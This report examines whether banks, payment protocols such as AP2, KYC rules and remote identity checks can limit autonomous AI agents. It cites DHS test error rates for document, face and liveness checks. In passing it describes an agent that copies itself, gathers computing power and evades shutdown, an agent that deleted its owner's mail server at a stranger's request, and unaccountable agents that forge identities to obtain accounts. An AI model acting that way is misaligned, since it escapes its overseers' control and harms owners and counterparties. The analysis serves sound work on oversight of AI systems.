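# How banks, platforms and payment networks limit what autonomous AI agents can do

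## Why an agent needs other parties' consent

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions such as browsing, buying or paying over many steps with little supervision. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Much of what an agent might do for its principal also involves a counterparty, the other side of a transaction, such as a shop that sells the goods, a bank that moves the money or a cloud provider that rents out the computers. A gatekeeper is any counterparty or intermediary whose refusal can stop the transaction.

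Banks and websites were turning away suspicious customers and automated visitors long before language models existed. Some writers on AI expect such controls to limit what agents can do, whatever their users allow and however capable the models become. Others doubt that these controls are reliable or widespread enough to hold back a persistent agent for long.

### The parties to one purchase

The first version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification for purchases by agents, gives the example of a woman who tells her agent to buy two concert tickets the moment they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The example shows how many parties have to agree.

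Under the newer version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user first approves a set of limits on a screen that must run on predictable code without a language model. This creates a "mandate", a digitally signed permission. The mandate contains the agent's own cryptographic key so that other software cannot use the mandate, and it should expire as soon as the task allows.

The AI developer can also block a task, because its usage rules may forbid the task or its model may decline it. AP2's *Core Concepts* gives Gemini and ChatGPT as examples of the agent a user talks to. The company behind such an agent also chooses which shops and wallets the agent will deal with.

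Then the agent has to reach the ticket seller's website. Many sites use a bot-detection service, which tells automated visitors from human ones by network, browser and behavioural signals and can block the agent before it sees a price. AP2 has no role for this service, yet the mandate is of little use if the page never loads. If it does load, the seller checks the order against the limits the woman signed and must return an error if any check fails.

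Payment brings in more firms. A digital wallet decides whether to release the means of payment to this agent. The seller's payment processor checks that the payment credential covers this particular order. The card network and the woman's bank come last. PayPal says in a post for developers that they authorise the payment with their standard risk models, and that the mandate only adds context. Any of these parties may also require extra confirmation, for instance in the woman's banking app, so the purchase may stall if she is asleep when the tickets go on sale.

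That makes eight parties, counting the wallet, although one firm can play several of the roles, so there may be fewer independent decisions. AP2 lists as a principle that the user is "always the ultimate authority". That authority covers her agent and her money, but she cannot make the seller sell or the bank pay. AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so its claim that she agreed is not accepted without her signature.

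### Agents with and without someone to answer for them

The ticket buyer's software is a delegated agent, which means it acts with the permission of an identified principal. An unaccountable agent has no identifiable person who answers for what it does. The two may run on the same model and send similar requests, so a counterparty can find it hard to tell them apart. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, points out that existing payment systems can confirm that a request carries a valid key without identifying whose agent sent it.

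*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a registry of agents, considers two ways an agent may come to operate without a principal. Somebody may set the agent up to act on its own behalf, or the agent may outlive its principal or become detached from them.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), an openly speculative paper, describes technology that would support the deliberate kind. Decentralised computing networks sell access to AI models by contract, and sealed hardware lets the agent generate keys that nobody can extract, not even the person who launched it. Responsibility is then spread across model providers, hardware makers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can see inside the agent or stop it. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that hold their own wallets and social-media accounts and issue tokens to pay for their upkeep. People put agents on such systems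 to make money, so somebody usually profits, but a counterparty would have trouble finding that person and holding them accountable.

The accidental kind is harder to classify. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers an agent that copies itself, secures computing power and evades shutdown. Nobody oversees the copies, but their actions remain attributable to the organisation that first deployed the agent, so they fall somewhere between the two kinds. That may change, because tracing harm back to a person gets harder as an agent produces offspring and alters itself over long deployments (*Self-Sovereign Agent*, 2026). According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), liability schemes that rely on an owner or guardian collapse once no human sponsor can be found. Most of this is hypothetical. Spore.fun is the only running system among these examples, and it is little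 evidence of how such an agent would fare at a bank.

### Capability and power

The general idea behind much of this debate comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think arguments about AI rely too heavily on the word "intelligence", and they replace it with two concepts, capability and power. Capability is roughly how well a system carries out tasks, and power is "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but have vastly more power, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to knowledge and technology.

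Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared route to disaster in two steps. Rising capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. They say people who expect superintelligence are pessimistic about separating capability from power and therefore work on alignment, which tries to ensure that even a very powerful system will not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but want to keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

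Getting better at mathematics does not give a model a bank account. Patel (2026) draws a similar distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, joking that if intelligence were the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person in history. But intelligence and power are related, because a capable enough system might gain power by earning money, persuading people to help it or breaking into a computer.

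Whether an agent with money has power depends on how power is defined. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, follows the literature on AI takeover and uses the word for anything, such as money, that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. An agent with money already has power on that definition, but on Narayanan and Kapoor's, its money gives it power only if someone will accept it. Both definitions are versions of what *Automatic Authorities* (2024) calls "power to", the ability to do things, as distinct from "power over" another party. A bank that declines a payment uses its power over the customer to limit what the customer's agent can do.

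The Knight First Amendment Institute essay supports its claim that outside limits will hold by comparing the problem with phishing, where the effective defences are email filters and browser protections rather than restrictions on who may write an email. On misaligned AI, it cites existing institutional controls, "from financial controls to safety regulations", as several layers of protection, but does not measure how often they work. Much of its case also rests on the caution of organisations that deploy AI, which will want to see a system perform reliably before they trust it with anything important. That caution is restraint by principals, while refusal by counterparties is a separate mechanism that has to work when the principal is careless or missing.

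Joseph Carlsmith, who is much more worried about catastrophe, also supports that mechanism. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", and names financial institutions and computing clusters among the places where monitoring and enforcement are likely. But he warns that stealing money or gaining computing power is much easier for a system skilled at hacking.

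### The gatekeeper argument

Applied to commerce, the distinction yields an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Acting in the world takes resources, such as money, accounts, goods and computing power.
2. Other parties hold those resources.
3. Those parties refuse software that they cannot verify.
4. So a user's permission is not enough for an agent to act.

The weak version of the conclusion is almost obvious. In the concert ticket example, the bank can decline a payment even though the user has signed for it. The claim that matters for AI risk is much stronger. It holds that an agent that nobody is accountable for cannot gather enough resources to do much. This also requires that the agent cannot steal what it needs, find one permissive firm after others have refused, or gain much influence without buying anything.

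Different kinds of evidence therefore test different steps.

| Step | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Acting takes resources | Cases of influence that needed no seller, bank or landlord |
| Other parties hold the resources | Thefts and break-ins by AI systems; payment tokens and computing markets open to anyone |
| Those parties refuse unverified software | Laws on who may hold an account; error rates of identity checks and bot detection; the commercial rewards for admitting agents; the use of hired people as stand-ins |
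| Permission is not enough | Disputes in which a platform shut out an agent that its user had authorised |

For example, a test in which software solves a certain puzzle is relevant only to the refusal premise, and only for sites that rely on that puzzle. It does not show whether a bank would accept the same software as a customer.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that firms will refuse to deal with unidentified agents, which is partly a claim about what firms want. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI agents act through a special kind of registered company, predicts that some counterparties will insist on knowing whom they are dealing with, especially in high-stakes transactions where they may need to recover damages. It predicts that many others will choose "comfortable ignorance", because verification costs money, slows sales and drives away agents that would prefer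 not to identify themselves. Dishonest agents could also present false credentials. If that forecast is right, firms are most likely to refuse unidentified agents where the law requires them to check identity, and less likely to do so where checking is merely prudent.

### Why gatekeepers refuse, and whom

Some refusals rest on a legal duty. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require financial firms to identify, verify and monitor their customers, and a user cannot release a bank from that duty by vouching for an agent. An agent also cannot easily become a lawful customer itself. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a hypothetical "Orphan AI" that tries to set up a corporation and keep the profits. Under existing rules the attempt fails immediately, because a corporation needs legal persons to oversee it.

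A firm can use a technical block, such as bot detection or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software), without relying on a statute. The block acts immediately, but it depends on whatever signals it can detect, so it can stop welcome visitors and miss unwelcome ones. The firm can loosen it the same day if it is reducing sales.

Contract is the remaining reason an agent needs consent. A website's terms of service may forbid automated access, and a card network's rules may set conditions for payments by agents. Such terms give a firm grounds to close an account or go to court, but they don't stop an agent by themselves. Those penalties are little threat to an agent that lacks the name and assets a person would have at risk. The reasons for needing consent often overlap, since a site that forbids bots in its terms may also run software to detect them.

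It also matters whether a gatekeeper refuses all software or only software that cannot show who is responsible for it. The first policy blocks the ticket buyer's agent, while the second would admit it if the gatekeeper could distinguish it from unaccountable agents. In the short term, AP2 relies on lists of approved agents that each firm compiles by hand. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses a more general tool, an ID for each agent, which counterparties could require before dealing with it. Firms that deal only with agents, or that give agents a separate interface, could require IDs fairly easily. It would be harder for a website that also serves ordinary programs, because those programs have no IDs and giving IDs to all software may be infeasible.

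If a shop blocks every automated visitor, it turns away delegated and unaccountable agents alike, regardless of whether they have a principal. A high block rate today is therefore weak evidence of what will happen once shops want delegated agents as customers and start to let them in.

### Knowing who is responsible

Even if the selective checks worked perfectly, and no agent could buy anything without a verified person behind it, a reckless person could still pass. Most identity checks try to establish only who is responsible for an agent, not how carefully anyone supervises it.

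*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. Anyone could have identified the agent's owner, but that did not prevent the deletion.

Payment mandates answer part of the objection. The ticket buyer's mandate caps the price and limits what the agent may buy, so her bank learns some of what the agent is allowed to do as well as her name. But she sets those limits herself. A careless user can sign a mandate that allows too much, and the agent will still pass the checks if it stays within that mandate.

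Defenders of identification can reply that a person who expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to watch it. That reason is weaker if the person might not have to pay. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that an owner may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision, which leaves the counterparty with the loss. The objection to identification is weaker for unaccountable agents, because identity checks are meant to detect a missing principal. It still holds for delegated agents, because a bank that has verified the woman's signature does not know whether she is watching what her agent does.

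## Know-your-customer rules and who may hold an account

A bank's duty to identify its customers has the firmest legal basis of any reason to refuse an AI agent. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules predate AI agents and do not mention them. They list the facts a bank must gather about a customer, and an agent cannot supply those facts about itself. They contain much less about who or what operates the account once it is open.

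### Opening an account in the United States

The main rule for US banks is section 1020.220 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which requires each bank to write and follow a Customer Identification Program. Before opening an account, the bank must obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. The identification number is a taxpayer number for US customers, but foreign customers can give a passport number instead.

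The bank then verifies the information it collected until it has "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. It may inspect a document such as a driver's license, compare the details with a credit bureau or public database, or do both. The customer does not have to appear in person. The bank may also verify identity within a reasonable time after opening the account, so its program must include terms for using the account in the meantime and rules for when to close it if the checks fail.

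If the customer is a company, the bank confirms that the company exists, for instance from its articles of incorporation, and then has to identify the people who own or control it. The second duty comes from a 2016 rule by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Banks previously had no such duty, and according to FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), criminals could therefore use the financial system anonymously.

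The current rule, in the eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, requires the bank to identify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. A company may have no owner that large, but it must always name somebody who runs it. The total is between one and five people, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners. The rule excludes listed companies and many regulated financial firms.

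The bank must verify the identities of the people the company names, but it may take the company's word that they are the right people to name unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on this. The check is therefore better at confirming that a named manager exists than that this person manages the company.

US authorities have been relaxing some of these rules. Since February 2026, a bank needs to identify a company's owners only when the company opens its first account there, when doubts arise, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN eases beneficial ownership reporting requirements* (2026). In November FinCEN proposed making that relief permanent. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) adds that the proposal would also let banks get the owners' details from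 third parties, provided the customer certifies them. There is also no federal register for checking a US company's answers, because an August 2026 rule permanently ended such companies' duty to report their owners to FinCEN, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*.

The bank must also check whether the customer is on government lists of known or suspected terrorists. In explaining the 2016 rule, FinCEN said that banks should use the owners' details for sanctions compliance too (Federal Register, 2016).

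Under section 1020.210, the bank then has to understand what the customer wants the account for, build a risk profile, and monitor for suspicious transactions and report them. It updates the customer's information "on a risk basis", with no fixed schedule, and keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

### Why software cannot be the customer

The identification rule divides customers into individuals and persons "other than an individual", such as corporations, partnerships and trusts. An agent is neither, and it has no date of birth, nationality or taxpayer number. The ownership rule also requires an individual behind a company, and an agent cannot fill that role.

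European law makes the same distinction. In *KYC Was Designed for Humans and Corporations*, De Roos notes that the EU's electronic identity system covers natural persons, legal persons and humans acting for them, while the EU's AI Act regulates autonomous systems without granting them legal personality. She suggests the law may eventually need a third category for agents. Her article appears on the site of Fourthline, which sells identity checks, but her description of current law does not depend on that. Hogan Lovells reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans to explore lighter KYC for smaller transactions. That could reduce the checks a firm must make, but it would not make software eligible to be a customer.

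An AI agent can't get around these rules by forming a company. Patrick McKenzie, who once worked at the payments firm Stripe and writes the newsletter Bits about Money, explains that companies often have other companies as owners and officers, so the bank follows the chain upwards until it reaches actual people. The "Orphan AI" would therefore be refused a bank account even if a company registry let it incorporate.

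### Lawful ways for an agent to control money

An agent can spend money without being anyone's customer. A customer can give it control in several ways, and in each case the bank identifies the customer but has no duty under know-your-customer rules to identify the software.

| Arrangement | Whom the bank identifies | Who normally answers to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own account | The user | The user |
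| A company account | The company, its large owners and one person who runs it | The company |
| A card with a spending limit | The holder of the account behind the card | The account holder, with losses capped by the limit |
| A sub-account for the agent | The holder of the main account | The holder of the main account |

Banks have begun to specify who is liable when an agent uses a customer's own account. Hunton's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo's terms from November 24, 2026 treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. Chase's terms from January 2027 are similar for customers who give an agent access. It is less certain how far the law supports such terms, and Hunton adds that regulators have indicated that liability for agents' transactions may need clarification. Zor Gorelov of Klaros Group thinks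 banks may escape liability for the errors of an agent that the customer authorised, and that some of it could shift to the AI company, but he cites no court ruling in his article to support this (Gorelov, in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*).

When a limited company holds an account, the bank identifies a person, but the company is normally liable for the debts and its owners risk only what they invested. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (2026) suggests giving each agent its own company, bank account and card, citing as an advantage that "the blast radius stays small". If a transaction goes wrong, however, the seller may be left with a claim against a company that has no assets.

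Cards and sub-accounts limit how much an agent can lose, but they don't add a new person to the bank's records. A customer might give an agent a virtual card with a $500 monthly limit for cloud-computing bills, or a sub-account so that it cannot reach the rest of the customer's money. Under the February relief, a company can also open more full accounts at the same bank without a new check on its owners, so many agents can use accounts that rely on a single check.

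### An agent that completes the paperwork

In April 2026 Meow Technologies, a US fintech firm that Arvanaghi runs, began letting agents apply for business bank accounts. According to the firm's announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), an agent can also "complete KYC", issue cards, send invoices and start payments. By default the agent cannot move money alone. The user decides whether to allow transfers or card spending, and sets the caps.

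The phrase "complete KYC" overstates the agent's part. A later post on the same site, *Founder Identity Verification* (Crawford, 2026), describes the identity check as the only step in forming a company and opening its account that a human must perform. The agent gives the founder a link to Plaid, an outside verification service. The founder photographs an identity document, takes a selfie, and enters an address and a Social Security number or foreign equivalent. Grasshopper Bank, which provides the banking services, runs its own checks on this information, and the agent receives only a pass or fail result.

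So the founder must still be identified, along with anyone else who owns a quarter of the company. A Meow support page, *How do I handle beneficial ownership for joint ventures*, says that each such owner must go through Plaid independently. Meow's technical documentation, *Onboard a business entity via the API*, is less strict. It requires identity verification and a primary representative who signs for the company, but the applicant can either send the representative a link or submit that person's details for Meow to check. The second option still identifies a human but does not clearly require that human to take part. Federal rules permit checks against databases, so this may well be lawful, but it does not fit easily with the claim that a person always performs the step. Whoever submits the application must also attest that they have authority to do so, and Meow reviews the application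 before opening an account.

Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a trial in which one of Meow's investors typed a single prompt and did nothing more until the verification documents needed his approval. An investor's praise is weak evidence about the service, but the post also acknowledges that the agent "isn't the legal account holder" and predicts that the law will stay that way.

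Meow has reduced the paperwork without changing who may be a customer. The firm reuses a founder's verified profile for later companies, so the agent does not have to ask for the documents again. One person could become the named owner of dozens of companies, each run by software, and the ownership rule includes no test of whether that person could supervise them all.

### Proposals to "know your agent"

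Several writers want banks to identify the software as well as the customer, an approach called "know your agent". In Gorelov's version, the bank would establish an agent's origin and owner, assess the risks of its behaviour and data use, and continue to monitor it. The customer would have to consent to defined limits on what the agent may do. CS Setty, chairman of the State Bank of India, has called for a similar framework that includes audit trails and a way to revoke an agent's permission, according to Financial Express' *Setty bats for ‘know your agent’ framework as AI enters banking* (2026).

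The most official backing so far for giving AI agents verifiable identities comes from an International Monetary Fund staff note, *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), which examines payments that software starts on a user's behalf. According to PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent*, Davidovic and Tourpe advise regulators to require financial bots to have verifiable identities linked to legal entities.

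People disagree about how much of this is new. Retail Banker International presents it as an extension of KYC's existing principles to another kind of actor. Davidovic and Tourpe see a gap in the existing system, because fraud models are designed to detect unusual human behaviour and work badly when an agent starts the payment. Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity* reports that they want banks to verify both the agent's identity and the authority its user gave it. *The IMF Wants Another Layer*, a blog post, replies that regulators would be basing rules on guesses about how agents will behave, and that agents will have been making payments for years before any such rules take effect.

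Incode, which sells identity checks, argues in *What the IMF Got Right About Know Your Agent* that the standards the IMF note endorses verify the agent and its permission but not the human behind them. Socure makes much the same argument in Biometric Update's *Socure launches Agent Intelligence to verify who’s behind AI agents* (2026). The gap may be real, but both firms sell products to fill it. A survey of 350 companies in PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce Pushes ‘Know Your Human’ Into Verification Processes* puts losses from weak identity systems at 3.1 percent of revenue. The verification firm Trulioo helped produce the survey, and the figure covers fraud, misidentification and compliance failures of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how much damage agents do.

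At a bank, linking an agent to a verified person mostly repeats KYC, because the bank already has that person's details. A record of which software is acting and what the customer allowed it to do would be more useful, because it could help settle disputes over whether an agent exceeded its instructions. It would help less with unaccountable agents, which have no verified customer behind them, as a bank already requires. An identity requirement would do more about those agents at shops and websites that have no KYC duty.

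### A barrier with deliberate gaps

McKenzie thinks KYC exists to reduce crime and terrorism at the margin, and that it can do this without being very good at identifying customers. He thinks many people misunderstand this purpose, and compares KYC with speed limits: a government that wants fewer road deaths sets rules that bring speeds down across the whole system, rather than trying to control every driver.

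For know-your-customer checks, US law mostly requires banks to have written programs and follow them. McKenzie says supervisors care far more about whether the program is adequate than about any individual customer. Some banks hold no copy of an identity document for long-standing customers, and their supervisors accept this. The president of the American Bankers Association says US banks open 140 to 160 million accounts a year, so even a very low error rate would let many bad applications through.

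KYC checks also produce evidence. A criminal usually has to lie to open a bank account, and the bank keeps a record of the false statement. Prosecutors often find the lie easier to prove than the crime it was meant to hide. The threat of prosecution does not deter an unaccountable agent, but it should make human helpers harder to find, since anyone who lets the agent use their name or signs a false certificate risks prison.

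McKenzie expects banks' imperfect filters to overlap, so that most serious activity runs into at least one that works. Such filters are more likely to catch a drug cartel, which moves large sums for years, than an agent that needs one modest account. The agent has to succeed only once, and software can fill in forms for very little money. According to Biometric Update's *AI agent identity takes shape across fraud detection and access controls*, the fraud-detection firm BioCatch says that nearly half of the agent activity it found in banks' online sessions occurred during account opening. This count comes from the vendor's own customers and mixes honest applicants with dishonest ones, but it suggests that filling in the form is no longer much of an obstacle for agents.

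The barrier probably gets stronger as the sums grow. Banks check riskier customers more closely, and McKenzie says most banks judge risk partly by the size of transactions and customer relationships. Ordinary retail customers get a simple identity check and light monitoring. An agent trying to build up serious wealth would have to move enough money to attract more attention. KYC is therefore better evidence that unaccountable agents will struggle to gather large resources through banks than that they cannot get an account at all.

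### What KYC stops

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules do little to limit an agent that acts on behalf of a principal. The agent cannot be the customer, but the principal can, and after the principal passes one check, the agent can do whatever the account and the bank's terms allow. The rules still constrain the principal, because someone who is on a sanctions list or lacks acceptable identification cannot avoid the check by having software apply.

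An unaccountable agent cannot honestly open an account, because it has no one to name as the account holder. It would need a person willing to take that role, a fake identity that passes the checks, or a form of money it can hold outside a bank.

KYC is weakest against an agent that loses its principal after the account is open. Identity checks happen mostly at the start, as McKenzie notes, and later monitoring mainly covers transactions. Suppose the owner of a small company dies, and the company's agent keeps sending invoices and paying for its computing. The bank still has a verified name on file and the payments look the same as before, so the account may stay open until something leads the bank to try to contact the owner.

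## Fabricated faces and documents in remote identity checks

An unaccountable agent has no real customer to present to a bank, so it might try to invent one. Whether that would work depends largely on remote identity verification, which checks who someone is online, usually from a photo of a document and a live image of their face. Generative AI has made convincing fake faces and documents cheap to produce, and government and academic tests now give some idea of how often the checks miss them.

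### What each check is for

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describe remote identity checks in detail. NIST, the US government's standards agency, wrote the guidelines mainly for federal agencies and the identity services they use. Banks have their own legal duty to verify customers, but the steps are similar.

The applicant first photographs a driver's license or passport. Software then looks for signs of forgery and compares the printed details with the barcode or machine-readable strip. NIST requires a live picture so that the firm can tell a physical card from a digital copy.

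The firm then checks the applicant's details against outside records, such as those of a motor vehicle department. A match shows that a person with that name, date of birth and identification number exists, but not that the applicant is that person. NIST also requires a search of death records.

Software or a trained employee compares a selfie with the portrait on the document to check that it belongs to the applicant. A photograph of the right face would also match, so a liveness test has to establish that a living person is in front of the camera. An active test requires the applicant to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive test only analyses the images.

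The firm can use device and network signals from the applicant's phone or computer to check whether the images come from a real camera, whether the phone number recently moved to a new device, and whether many applications are arriving from the same place. NIST recommends some of these checks against "scaled and automated attacks", so they are the part of the process aimed most directly at software. They might also flag an honest customer whose agent filled in the form.

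Staff may also review doubtful cases or hold a video call with the applicant. NIST requires staff to make unpredictable requests on these calls, such as asking the applicant to move, because this makes manipulated video easier to detect. Reviewers can make mistakes or collude with applicants, so NIST also requires controls against insider fraud and annual assessments of reviewers' skills.

### False images and false video

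Technical standards describe two broad classes of attack. A presentation attack shows the camera something false, such as a mask. An injection attack bypasses the applicant's camera and feeds false images or video into the system.

Standards bodies wrote rules for testing presentation attacks before they wrote rules for injection attacks. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that a European specification, CEN/TS 18099, complements the older international standard by defining how to test for injection. ETSI, a European standards body, now requires independent injection testing in its standard for firms that verify identities for "trust services" such as electronic signatures.

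A liveness system that rejects every mask in tests may still accept injected video. According to NIST, comparing faces does nothing to prevent injection. Liveness tests and live document capture make it harder, because the false video has to pass them too, but NIST says they cannot deal with every case. It considers all remote checks vulnerable to some extent, including video calls with trained staff.

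### Accepted fakes and rejected customers

Each check has two error rates, the share of attacks it accepts and the share of genuine users it rejects. Most systems give each attempt a score and accept those above a cutoff. A higher cutoff stops more attacks but turns away more genuine users with a blurred photo or a face that has changed since their license was issued.

US banks open roughly 150 million new accounts a year. At that scale, a check that rejected 5 percent of genuine users would fail about 7.5 million honest applications. A bank loses business each time it rejects a genuine customer, but it may never learn about a fake customer who behaves well, so it has a reason to set the cutoff for passing fairly low.

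Under NIST's limits, a document checker may accept up to 10 percent of forgeries and reject up to 10 percent of genuine documents. Face comparison may produce at most one false match in 10,000 and one false rejection in 100. A liveness test must accept fewer than 7 percent of impostor attacks.

### What the US government's tests found

The most useful independent measurements come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran at a laboratory in Maryland. It tested face comparison, document checks and liveness separately and published the results without naming vendors, though several have since identified themselves.

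Face comparison did best. The test used 1,632 volunteers and three common smartphone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten of the 16 systems met the minimum standard, and one vendor reported only 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the real person. Only seven systems had acceptable rates in that harder test.

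Documents were a much bigger problem. DHS tested seven systems on genuine documents and on forgeries from a federal investigations laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five systems accepted too many forgeries and only one met the minimum standard for both error rates. Accounts of the sample differ. Biometric Update mentions documents from Maryland and California, while Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a vendor webinar, describes more than 2,000 documents from 24 states.

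Liveness detection results varied widely in a DHS test of six active and 12 passive systems. Three of the active systems but only one of the passive ones met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The table gives some of the document and liveness results.

| System | Fakes accepted | Genuine users or documents rejected |
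|---|---|---|
| Document checker 5 | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Document checker 4 | Over 10% | Over 97% |
| Paravision, passive liveness | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security, active liveness | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| An unnamed active liveness system | 0% | About 6% |

The unnamed liveness system stopped every attack but rejected too many real people to meet the standard. Document checker 5 rejected almost no genuine documents but accepted about one forgery in seven. Error rates depend on the quality of the system as well as the choice of cutoff. Document checker 4 rejected nearly every genuine document and still accepted some forgeries, while Paravision's system did well on both measures. A firm can therefore reduce both error rates by buying a better system.

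These figures are more informative than vendors' own claims, but they describe laboratory attacks. The liveness test covered presentation attacks, so a bank cannot infer from a score of zero how the system would handle injected video. The results also depend on which attacks the laboratory tried. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in an earlier round one system missed 88 percent of attacks that used screens and printouts, although the median system missed 2 percent. DHS withheld the error rates for documents in that round to avoid helping fraudsters, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

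The error rate for a single attempt can also understate the risk from an applicant who keeps trying. RIVR's second-best document checker accepted just under 5.7 percent of forgeries. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an applicant who tried a dozen times would get at least one forgery accepted about half the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a system that catches one forgery will probably catch similar ones, and device signals may reveal the repeated attempts. Device signals matter more against agents, which can reapply with little effort.

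### Evidence on live deepfakes and fraud

Research on live deepfakes is at an earlier stage. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) compares genuine users with people using real-time face swaps, which replace the face of the person on camera. Across 108 live sessions, random requests for gestures improved detection overall, but some requests helped little or not at all, depending on how the attack was set up. The attackers also took longer to satisfy the system, which could serve as another warning sign. The results suggest that the choice of gesture matters, but with so few sessions, they are weaker evidence of how often a commercial check fails.

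*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* tests whether a phone's motion sensors can help distinguish a genuine selfie from a false one. Its experiments use controlled stand-ins for attacks rather than a full injection test, so they don't measure that failure rate either.

Fraud reports can't show how often fakes pass identity checks, because they cover only cases where a bank noticed something wrong. In November 2024 FinCEN warned banks that reports of suspected deepfakes had been increasing since 2023, often in connection with false identity documents. That increase may partly reflect closer attention by banks.

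Commercial forecasts have the same problem. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports a projection by Shufti, which sells identity checks, that deepfake identity fraud would grow by 495 percent in a year. The projection is based on data about attempts, so the sixfold increase could mean many more successful frauds or just many more rejected ones.

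### Why tests of human observers are a poor guide

Business Standard quotes an executive at Check Point, a security vendor, as saying that even trained experts identified AI-generated faces only 41 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the public. The numbers almost certainly come from an experiment that Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*.

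In that experiment, 63 "super-recognizers", people with exceptional ability to recognise faces, scored the 41 percent. They had no training in spotting AI images, so describing this as the score of trained experts is misleading. Two comparison groups, of 61 and 62 people, scored 31 and 30 percent. Gray and colleagues then gave new participants about five minutes of training, after which super-recognizers scored 64 percent and ordinary participants 51 percent.

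The scores also count only AI faces that people correctly labelled "not real". Untrained participants tended to call any face real, which lowered their scores. After accounting for this tendency, Gray and colleagues found that the untrained super-recognizers performed no better than chance and the other groups did worse than chance. Results also depend on the images and the training. The University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* describes a separate project in which the best participants became nearly perfect at spotting AI faces.

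Participants in the experiment saw one still image for up to ten seconds and had nothing to compare it with, whereas a bank can compare the face with a document, test for liveness and examine the device. A perfectly realistic face may therefore still fail. But a system that detects every AI-generated face could still accept a forged document with a photo of a real person. The experiment is mainly relevant to human review, and suggests that staff need training and shouldn't decide by eye alone.

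### Synthetic identities and reused checks

A synthetic identity is an invented person assembled from real and fabricated details. An impostor who claims to be a real customer has to match that customer's face, but a synthetic identity may have no original face to match, because the document and the selfie can show the same invented person. Face comparison offers little protection in that case, despite its excellent results in RIVR. The defence depends on detecting a forged document or finding that the details do not belong together, and document checking was the weakest part of the DHS tests.

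Business Standard, citing Check Point, reports that the operator of the OnlyFake service admitted selling more than 10,000 AI-generated identity documents. Customers used them to pass checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, but the sales figure does not measure how many attempts worked.

A fake identity that passes one check becomes easier to use in the next. Under NIST's guidelines, an account at a bank that has verified its customer can count as identity evidence elsewhere, as can a mobile phone account. An applicant may also prove control of an online bank account by logging in or confirming a tiny payment. This is sensible for honest customers, since the bank has already done some of the checking, but if the bank accepted a fake, the next firm may treat the resulting account as evidence. NIST also suggests checking how long an account has existed, which helps against new fake accounts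 but makes older ones look more credible.

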